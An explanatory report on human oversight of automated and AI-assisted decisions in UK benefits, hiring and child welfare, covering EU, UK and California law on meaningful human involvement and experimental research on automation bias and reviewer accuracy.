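# Human oversight of AI decisions in government benefits and employment, and the skills it requires

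## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI decision?

Public agencies and employers use software to help decide who gets a benefit, whose claim needs a fraud check and which applicants reach an interview. Human oversight means that people monitor such a system, judge its outputs and can change or stop them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, requires the active involvement of at least one person who can intervene (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that sufficiently reduces the risks of using a system for a particular task. By that definition, an employee who merely happens to see the output is not overseeing the system, because somebody has to give them that job and train them for it.

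The question is pressing because changes to UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Many organisations may also have misjudged how far people are involved in their decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the UK's data protection regulator found that employers often described recruitment tools as mere support when no person was meaningfully involved.

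### A request for a benefit advance

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance, up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid new claimants 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. It checks requests with a machine-learning model, a program trained on the outcomes of past requests to identify features of a claim that tend to go with fraud.

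DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool from December 2025, describes how DWP handles a request for an advance. The benefit system sends the claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the model rates the request as high risk, a DWP employee reviews all the available and relevant information, then approves or declines the request before any money is paid. Claimants whose flagged requests succeed wait a median of one day longer than people whose requests went through automatically. A claimant whose request fails can appeal or ask again, and the refusal does not by itself end the Universal Credit claim.

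DWP does not tell the employee the risk rating or that the model sent the case. It also mixes in a control group of requests, so that receiving a case is not itself a sign of suspicion. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, an outside account by a campaign group, describes much the same arrangement, in which caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high- and low-scoring cases without the scores.

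DWP's assurance that there is "always a human intervention and decision" covers only the requests that the model flags. Other requests can go through without anyone looking at them. This suits honest claimants, but it also means that fraud the model misses never reaches a reviewer by this route. Refusals are few compared with advances. DWP's most senior official told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

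### A job application with a score

The second case is a hypothetical example from Gaube and colleagues. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers. Another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. The manager knows how to assess applicants, has had some training in reading the score and may ignore it. The manager is also accountable to a group leader for getting the job done quickly.

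Suppose an applicant has a poor microphone and speaks English as a second language. The transcription is full of errors, so the software scores garbled text and gives her 35 percent. A warning tool shows the manager the audio quality and the word error rate (the share of words transcribed incorrectly). The manager should now set the score aside, watch the recording and judge the applicant directly. A reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output in this way is called an override.

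Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The loop can break at any point. For example, before a manager can disregard an applicant's score because of transcription errors, someone must have built a warning about the errors and put it on the screen. The manager must notice the warning and understand that, with so many errors, a low score is very weak evidence about the applicant. The manager also needs permission to ignore the score, the skill to assess people without it, and time to do so.

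The weak point of this oversight seems to be time. Gaube and colleagues list large numbers of applicants and short review times as reasons why a manager might miss an unsuitable score. They also want the manager to check recordings for accents and dialects that could cause transcription errors, but a manager who listens to every recording does much of the work the software was supposed to save.

### When software supports a decision and when it makes one

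Both cases are officially decision support, in which software scores, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides. In automated decision-making (ADM), software makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. Under the draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the legal rules on ADM apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and it lacks meaningful human involvement. Much office software that only helps with decisions falls outside these rules, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The distinction depends mostly on what counts as "meaningful", and lawyers and philosophers have their own tests for that.

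It also matters which decision one looks at. The ICO warns that an organisation which misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point. Say that 400 people apply for the job above and the manager opens only the 40 files with the highest scores. The manager chooses among those 40 applicants, but the other 360 are rejected on their scores alone, however conscientiously the manager reads the files that were opened.

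Even a reviewer who opens every file may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EU names automation bias in the AI Act, its main law on AI systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the consequences. Experiments can measure how often reviewers actually defer to a system.

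To deal with this risk, DWP hides the score from its reviewer, while the hiring manager sees it together with warnings about its quality. The second approach is closer to EDPS's advice that systems should show reviewers a confidence score and a rationale. Both choices can be sensible because the reviewers have different jobs. The DWP employee decides afresh on the evidence, so a risk rating would add little except suspicion. The hiring manager needs to see the score to judge whether it deserves any trust.

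However, when the score is hidden, employees may not know that a model sent them a case. They then cannot report that the model keeps sending the wrong ones, so DWP has to find that out from totals across cases.

It also changes what the reviewer needs to know. AI literacy is the knowledge needed to use an AI system while understanding its limits and possible harms. For the hiring manager, that includes knowing what the software based the 35 percent on. The DWP employee never handles the tool and mainly needs to know about claims and evidence, while the people who monitor the model need the AI literacy. That may be why DWP entered "N/A" under required training, but the entry doesn't show how well the department prepares its reviewers for the decision itself.

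All of this also applies to systems that don't use machine learning. The ICO points out that ADM need not involve AI or complex algorithms, and the EDPS likewise includes systems that follow predefined rules. For example, a program might suspend a payment whenever recorded earnings pass a limit. If the earnings record is wrong, or the programmer misread the law, the claimant still loses the money, and the program will repeat the mistake in every similar case. The reviewer has much the same task of noticing that the output does not fit the person, and still needs the power to act on it. Reviewers can read simple rules, but this helps only if they also check the input data.

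### One case, many cases, or no system at all

A person who reviews a case before the decision takes effect can still prevent harm, which is why the European Data Protection Supervisor considers this the most important moment for oversight. But a reviewer looking at a single case cannot see a pattern across cases, such as a model flagging too many people of one nationality. To detect that, someone has to count how many people of each nationality the model flags.

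DWP does count. In its yearly fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), it uses a measure called relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = share of a group with some outcome ÷ share of the comparison group with that outcome

A value of 1 means that the two groups fare the same, and DWP calls a disparity notable when the value is below 0.80 or above 1.25. DWP calculates one value for how often the model flags people in each group and another for how often employees refuse the flagged requests. It treats a refusal as proof that the flag was right.

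For 2024–25, DWP found that the model was more likely to flag requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, while employees refused flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. Suppose the model flags 4 percent of requests from non-UK nationals and 2 percent from UK nationals, and employees refuse half of the flagged requests in each group. A flag is then equally reliable for both groups, but 2 in every 100 requests from non-UK nationals go through a needless review, compared with 1 in every 100 from UK nationals. The actual results were worse for some age groups, because the model flagged their requests more often than those of the comparison group and a smaller share of the flags were correct. DWP judged that there was minimal concern of discrimination, kept the model running and decided to retrain it.

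Counting cases this way relies on competent reviewers. Because a refusal counts as a correct flag, an employee who wrongly refuses an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate. Another limitation is that, of the characteristics that UK equality law protects, such as race, sex and disability, DWP could measure only age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

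When there are too many cases to check each one, an organisation can have people review a sample. The EDPS accepts this as practical but points out that the review usually comes after the decision has taken effect and may not help people whose cases are not in the sample.

Oversight also includes deciding whether to use the system at all. Before it used the model and other data-driven checks, DWP paid advances only to claimants who had attended a face-to-face appointment, and it could in principle return to that. The employer in the hiring example could decide that transcripts of accented speech should not be used to score anyone. Whoever runs the organisation has to make these decisions, because reviewers cannot make them one file at a time.

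People in the field often speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". *Human Agency and Oversight* takes its definitions of these terms from the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. A person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, while a person on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. A person in command oversees the system's whole activity and decides when and how to use it. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that this can include deciding not to use it. Writers use the terms inconsistently, and Baum and Laux (2026) call them "vexingly ambiguous" in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, so it is usually safer to ask which cases a person sees, and when.

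Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by the people who carry it out. Their hiring example has three:

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they must be good at | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Assessing applicants; using the score as decision support | Audio quality, transcription errors and accents in single recordings | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
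| Systemic | Technician | Reading technical benchmarks | Error and fairness measures, and shifts in scores between groups | Warn the others; stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Assessing fairness problems in AI | Problems that the other two report | Warn the others; stop the scoring; suggest fixes |

The manager may know that one score is nonsense without knowing whether a hundred others are. The technician can see on the dashboard that one group's scores have fallen, but cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the cause is bad microphones or a weaker set of applicants. The compliance officer has to judge whether any of this amounts to unfair treatment. The three therefore have to talk to each other, and Gaube and colleagues noticed when writing out the example that two appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Their framework, which came out of a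 2025 research seminar, is still a proposal. They tried it on four written cases, including hiring, but did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors.

### Who acts over the life of a system

The AI lifecycle runs from the decision to use a system through design, building, testing, purchase and deployment to monitoring and retirement. Most of these stages happen before a reviewer sees a case.

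The developer designs and builds the system. In the hiring example, the developer is responsible for choosing the 1,000 past applicants, testing the transcription on poor recordings and building the warning tool. Without that tool, the manager has no warning to act on. Under the AI Act's *Recital 73*, the developer of a high-risk system, whom the Act calls the provider, should therefore identify suitable oversight measures before the product goes on the market.

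The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system. It decides how many files each manager gets, who may override a score and what happens to a manager who does so often. *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises the deployer's legal duty to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer and deployer can be the same body. DWP, for example, reports no third-party involvement in its model, which it retrains when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Retiring a system also takes some preparation, because managers who have relied on a score for years may be out of practice at judging applicants without one.

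The reviewer joins once the system is running, with whatever information, time and authority the developer and deployer have provided.

The person affected by a decision supplies the data and lives with the result. A claimant whom DWP refuses can appeal in the ordinary way, though DWP has no separate process for cases that the model flagged. EDPS recommends that organisations collect feedback from the people affected, who often notice faults that developers and auditors miss. Unless somebody plays the recording, the applicant with the bad microphone may be the only person who knows what she said in the interview.

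## When does human involvement count as meaningful?

The EU, the UK and California all have special rules for ADM, and in all three an organisation can avoid them by showing that a person was sufficiently involved in the decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may be entitled to an explanation and to have a person look at her case again if nobody was meaningfully involved, but if the hiring manager was, the applicant has to rely on ordinary employment, equality and data protection law instead.

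### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban that applies even when nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine for Uber.

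Article 22 does not use the word "meaningful", and if "solely" is read literally, an employer could escape the ban by having somebody click "confirm". European regulators ruled this out in guidance. The ICO summarised that guidance in 2019, when the UK still applied EU law: reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

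The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) was about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but would not say how much weight each factor had. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

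In December 2023 the Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would not have owed the woman an explanation.

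The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells test scores to employers. If employers turn down nearly everyone below a certain score, the testing company may itself be making decisions under Article 22, even though it never rejects anyone. The Court did not say how closely decisions have to follow the score. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but it's unclear whether 70 percent would be.

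### The UK's new test

Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

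Under the old Article 22, an organisation that failed the test needed an exception to the ban. Under the new articles, it can usually go ahead if it provides the safeguards, so it has less to lose by admitting that a decision is automated. The rules are stricter for sensitive data. An agency that decides disability benefit claims needs health data, so under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 it can automate those decisions only with the claimant's explicit consent or under one of two narrower conditions that also require a substantial public interest.

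In the same draft, the ICO sets out what the reviewer should do and be able to do:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

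The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

One of the ICO's examples suggests that a fairly light review can be enough. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO calls this meaningful, but it doesn't mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late, which seems to be the main thing a person could add here.

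The ICO's draft excludes from ADM any system that merely applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card. This exclusion might also cover the earlier example of a program that suspends payments above an earnings limit. The ICO does count an automatic evaluation of entitlement based on profiling as ADM, but it's unclear whether it would count a system that applies a complicated set of fixed benefit rules.

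British and EU law may also now differ on whether a score can itself be an automated decision. Elsewhere in its draft, the ICO describes an insurer that bases premiums on a risk score. It classes the score as profiling and the setting of the premium as the automated decision, whereas under SCHUFA the score can be the decision. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

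The guidance was still in draft in late November 2026, when the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* described it as forthcoming. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Technology* page gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 30 September 2026, the regulator became the Information Commission, with a new governance structure and, according to the ICO (2026), the same regulatory functions. It still uses the abbreviation ICO.

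A statutory code of practice on AI and ADM will follow, but the regulator has made less progress on it. The regulations that require the code came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The regulator was collecting evidence for it until 20 November, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026). The code will carry more legal weight than the guidance. Courts must take it into account in relevant cases, and the regulator must have regard to it in enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

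### California's definition

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, put a definition of human involvement into its regulations themselves (section 7001 of the state's privacy regulations). A business falls under the ADM rules if it uses technology to replace human decision-making, or to "substantially replace" it, which means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must meet three requirements:

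- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer who meets only two of these requirements does not count. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. From then on, they must notify people before using the technology, answer requests for information about how they used it and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover California benefits agencies.

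California requires less knowledge than the ICO. A recruiter who knows that a score of 35 percent means "poor predicted fit", and knows how to combine that with a CV, may well satisfy California. The ICO would also want the recruiter to understand the system's limitations, such as its trouble with accents.

### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Lawyers apply these tests to sort decisions into automated and human ones. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what a person needs to reduce a system's risks, and propose four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose software recommends stopping a family's housing benefit because it has counted one month's wages twice. A caseworker who fails to meet just one of the conditions can let the error through.

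Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. A caseworker who lacks it might find the double count, understand it and want to correct it, but the benefit system doesn't accept changes from staff of her grade, and the payment stops overnight.

Epistemic access means being able to know what matters about the situation, including how the system works and what one can do about its output. A caseworker may have full authority, energy and the desire to get the case right, but he can't find an error if his screen shows only a claim number and "stop payment" and he can't open the database that holds the payslips.

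Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Suppose the caseworker has the payslips on her screen and knows she should compare them with the proposal, but she is ten hours into a shift, loses concentration on the first page and clicks "accept".

Someone with fitting intentions wants to fulfil the purpose of oversight. A caseworker without them could be alert, fully informed and free to correct the error. He might notice the double count but let the payment stop because his team gets a bonus for each claim it closes.

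Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. If they're right, an agency can't fairly blame a caseworker for missing the double count when it gave him no payslips.

The caseworker with the bonus arguably passes the legal tests in both the UK and California, because he reviewed the case, understood it and had the power to change the decision. That may be right, since a person did make the decision. The family needs an appeal or a misconduct complaint, and the safeguards for automated decisions would be a poor substitute. But it also means that legally "meaningful" involvement doesn't guarantee good oversight.

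| What the reviewer needs | EU: Article 22 and regulators' guidance | UK: ICO's draft | California | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the outcome | Authority to go against the recommendation | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Causal power |
| Understanding of the system | Competence | Understands logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Can interpret and use the output | Epistemic access |
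| Evidence about the person | Relevant data | Relevant data and factors | Any other relevant information | Epistemic access |
| Actual consideration | Weighs up and interprets the recommendation | Assesses and reviews every decision | Reviews and analyses output and other information | Needs self-control and fitting intentions |
| Good motives | No separate condition | No separate condition | No separate condition | Fitting intentions |

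The European Data Protection Supervisor distinguishes between meaningful and effective oversight in a paper that it says is not a legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making results fairer. These definitions largely overlap, since better decisions usually mean better outcomes, but "meaningful" seems to emphasize the person's role and "effective" the results.

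Both of the Supervisor's definitions are more demanding than the legal tests. Suppose a reviewer carefully reads 100 files, of which the software got 10 wrong, and changes 12 decisions. If 6 changes are corrections and 6 are new mistakes, 10 decisions are still wrong. Under the UK draft, her involvement could count as meaningful in all 100 cases. By the Supervisor's standard, her oversight is hard to call effective, or even meaningful, because the decisions are no better overall.

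The Supervisor also warns that formal authority may not be enough. Reviewers may be afraid to override an output in case it later proves correct, or may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. Even staff who are told they may override outputs will probably do so rarely if their manager questions them only about their overrides.

### Two minutes and a score

A hypothetical caseworker reviews proposals to refuse hardship payments and is allowed to override any of them. Her screen shows a risk score of 82 and two buttons. Her target is two minutes per case, or about 210 cases in a seven-hour day.

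She has authority, so she passes that part of every test. She fails the UK draft because she cannot take into account the data and factors behind the decision, and she probably can't explain why the score is 82. A recruiter in the same position would fail California's test because they would have no other relevant information. Under Article 22, an agency could hardly claim that she weighs up the recommendation, because she has nothing to compare it with. Her decisions also draw strongly on the score, so if an outside company supplies it, that company may be making automated decisions under SCHUFA. She also lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The Supervisor would have the agency treat the system as if it operated alone and design the oversight accordingly.

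This case is less borderline than it looks, and the missing file matters more than the two minutes. DWP's arrangement for benefit advances is almost the reverse, because its employees see all the available information but no score.

Now suppose that the agency gives her the file but keeps the target. None of the tests includes a minimum time. Two minutes may be enough to see that a payslip belongs to a different person, but too short to assess a self-employed claimant with a year of irregular income. Whether her involvement is meaningful then depends on what she does with the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement alone is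 weak evidence of rubber-stamping (approving an output without considering whether it is right), because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly all the time. The agency would need some record of her reasoning, such as a note of which document she checked. If it finds that she reads the simple files but approves the difficult ones unread, her involvement is meaningful in some cases and not in others.

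Failing the test does not by itself make the refusals unlawful, but in the UK the agency would have to provide the Article 22C safeguards, including human intervention. Hogan Lovells stress that this intervention, which comes after a solely automated decision, is different from human involvement while the decision is being made. The agency could not meet the duty by sending the case back to the same screen. European guidance, which the ICO has quoted, requires someone with the authority and capability to change the decision to assess all the relevant data, including anything the claimant has added.

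### Do the rules cover too little?

EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, objected that the ICO's draft covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. EPIC sees a "massive loophole" when someone acts solely on the system's conclusion, because a person could press a button while the software makes all the decisions that matter.

The ICO says that a person who only presses a button makes a token gesture, so the decision remains solely automated and the rules on such decisions apply. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* notes that the regulator repeated in November 2026 that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside those rules.

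The organisation that uses the system is the first to judge whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved. If it wrongly classes the system as decision support, it won't tell applicants about an automated decision, and they will have little reason to challenge one. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found this happening when it spoke to 30 employers about recruitment. EPIC adds that contesting a decision takes time and evidence, and that a successful challenge may come too late if the employer has already filled the job.

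Rules can extend to decisions that people make with the help of software. In Australia, a transparency duty that starts on 10 December 2026 also covers software that is a key factor in a human decision, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). But it only requires organisations to disclose the practice in their privacy policies. An earlier draft of California's regulations included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the regulator dropped those words in 2025. The EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems apply even when a person makes the final decision.

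Parliament set the basic scope of the ICO's guidance by writing the "no meaningful human involvement" test into Article 22A, but the ICO chose how much detail to give. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment that predates EPIC's comments, describes a more ambitious option. Under it, the ICO would have described varying degrees of human involvement, stated which stages of automation counted as meaningful, and reviewed technical and organisational measures that could help organisations comply. The ICO expected this option to produce the most public confidence, but rejected it because it would take longer and cost more, and might overburden smaller organisations as well as the regulator. It described the guidance it chose as an interim solution until the statutory code.

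Those are reasonable grounds for publishing quickly, but an agency would need the graded guidance to judge whether the caseworker with a full file and two minutes is meaningfully involved. The ICO also has only weak evidence of how common such cases are. Only 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using ADM in 2024, and the ICO infers from this that many systems retain some human involvement. Given what it learned from the 30 employers, the figure could be low partly because businesses don't recognise ADM when they use it. In a separate survey that the ICO cites, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but that doesn't establish whether the people checking had the file, the authority or the time to change anything.

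## How often do reviewers catch AI errors, and how can one tell?

Nobody has a general figure for how often reviewers catch AI errors. In the closest thing to a field test, child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania rejected 43 percent of the recommendations that software had made by mistake. High-school students in a 2025 experiment adopted about half of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions. In other experiments, people who could overrule a good system made its results worse. An organisation therefore has to test its own reviewers, and counting how often they override the system is not enough.

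### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which calls need investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely it is that authorities will later place a child outside the home, or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of placement reaches 18, the call gets a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wants to close it without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

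The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. It left out calls the law required the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse, because workers had no choice about them.

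Workers investigated 57 percent of the calls that should not have had the mandatory label. They rejected the label for the other 43 percent, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Across all calls with the label, they investigated 66 percent and rejected the label for 34 percent. They must therefore have rejected fewer than 34 percent of the correct labels, so they could tell correct labels from mistaken ones to some extent.

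The reviewers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When a score was too high, their decisions differed little from those on correctly scored calls, except in the highest band. The same pattern would be a problem in fraud checks on benefit claims, where a score that is too high puts an honest claimant under suspicion.

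The 43 percent is only a rough catch rate. A label counts as mistaken here if correct inputs would have changed it, but the model can also misjudge a family when its inputs are correct. A worker may have good reasons to investigate a call with a low score, such as what the caller said. Some recalculated scores may also reflect facts that changed after the call, for example which adult was the suspected perpetrator.

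Social workers' findings from their visits to the families are better evidence of the call workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers accepted the family for services in more than half of the cases where the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The call workers seem to have picked out families who needed help but whom the model had scored too low.

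They didn't ignore the model, either. They investigated 58 percent of the calls that would have received a mandatory label before the model was introduced, and 71 percent afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the correct records and had learned to assess calls without a score. Workers who joined later and have always had a score might do worse, but we can't tell from the data, which are now almost nine years old.

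### Deference and prior beliefs

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer more to software than to a human expert. In their first experiment, 605 participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The source made no significant difference, so the researchers found no automation bias.

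The participants may still have been bad at catching errors. Someone who follows mistaken advice equally often from an algorithm and an expert shows no automation bias in this design, but still lets the mistakes through. The experiment also tested people on a single occasion, whereas a caseworker may come to trust a system over months of use.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the first and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

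The third experiment is the most relevant to public agencies because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed no automation bias and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over an algorithm with discriminatory results had made civil servants more alert to the problem. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the scandal was the cause or whether civil servants were already less prone to selective adherence before it.

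Dutch police officers did show a related tendency in *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. An officer who works like this will miss errors that confirm his hunches, including any that come from a prejudice he shares with the system, though he might still correct a recommendation that surprises him because it ignores local conditions.

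Other people follow wrong advice even when they could work out the answer themselves. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high-school seniors solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions, and reading a short text about ChatGPT's limitations did not reduce this. The students had less at stake than a caseworker does, but their puzzles had clear answers, which many benefit claims and job applications don't.

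### People and AI together

A reviewer can also make a decision worse by overriding an AI output that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that different measures of performance can share one scale. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

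The second figure combines two opposite results. Involving people lowered performance compared with the AI alone when the AI was better than people at the task (g = −0.54), but the combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the software.

They illustrate this with two tasks that other researchers had set up in the same way. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people working with the AI 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people working with the AI 90 percent. People improved on the AI's results only in the bird task, where they were more accurate than the AI.

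An agency that wants to know whether its caseworkers will improve on its software should therefore find out how well they decide without it. If the law doesn't let the agency automate the decision, the comparison between people using AI and people working alone matters more, and people usually did better with the AI. But an average over laboratory tasks is weak evidence about any particular benefits office, because results varied widely between experiments and many participants were students or online workers.

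Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, they report much the same pattern from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results measured the AI alone, so the second figure comes from far fewer results.

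AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The researchers also excluded experiments with rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models. Agencies use such systems to flag claims, so the older analysis may be the better guide for them.

### Why the results differ

Reviewers can catch an error only if something they see conflicts with the output. The workers in Allegheny County could compare the output with the call itself and the correct records. The hypothetical caseworker with only a score and two buttons would catch almost no errors unless she overrode scores at random.

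How reviewers treat software's output also depends on the kind of task. A reviewer can check whether software has counted a payslip twice, but nobody can check a forecast of how well an applicant will do a job when making the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where the answer can be checked at the time, such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a patient. In forecasting, they have more often found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen software make mistakes ignore it even when it predicts better than they do.

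Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector, conclude from decades of research that automation bias affects experts as much as novices. This seems to conflict with the results from Allegheny County and the bird pictures. But expertise helps only if reviewers keep looking at the evidence, as the county's workers evidently did.

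Whether people keep checking an AI system's output may depend on the kind of help it gives them. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, the answers, or both. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports that people relied more on the system over time when it used formats built for speed, especially direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors.

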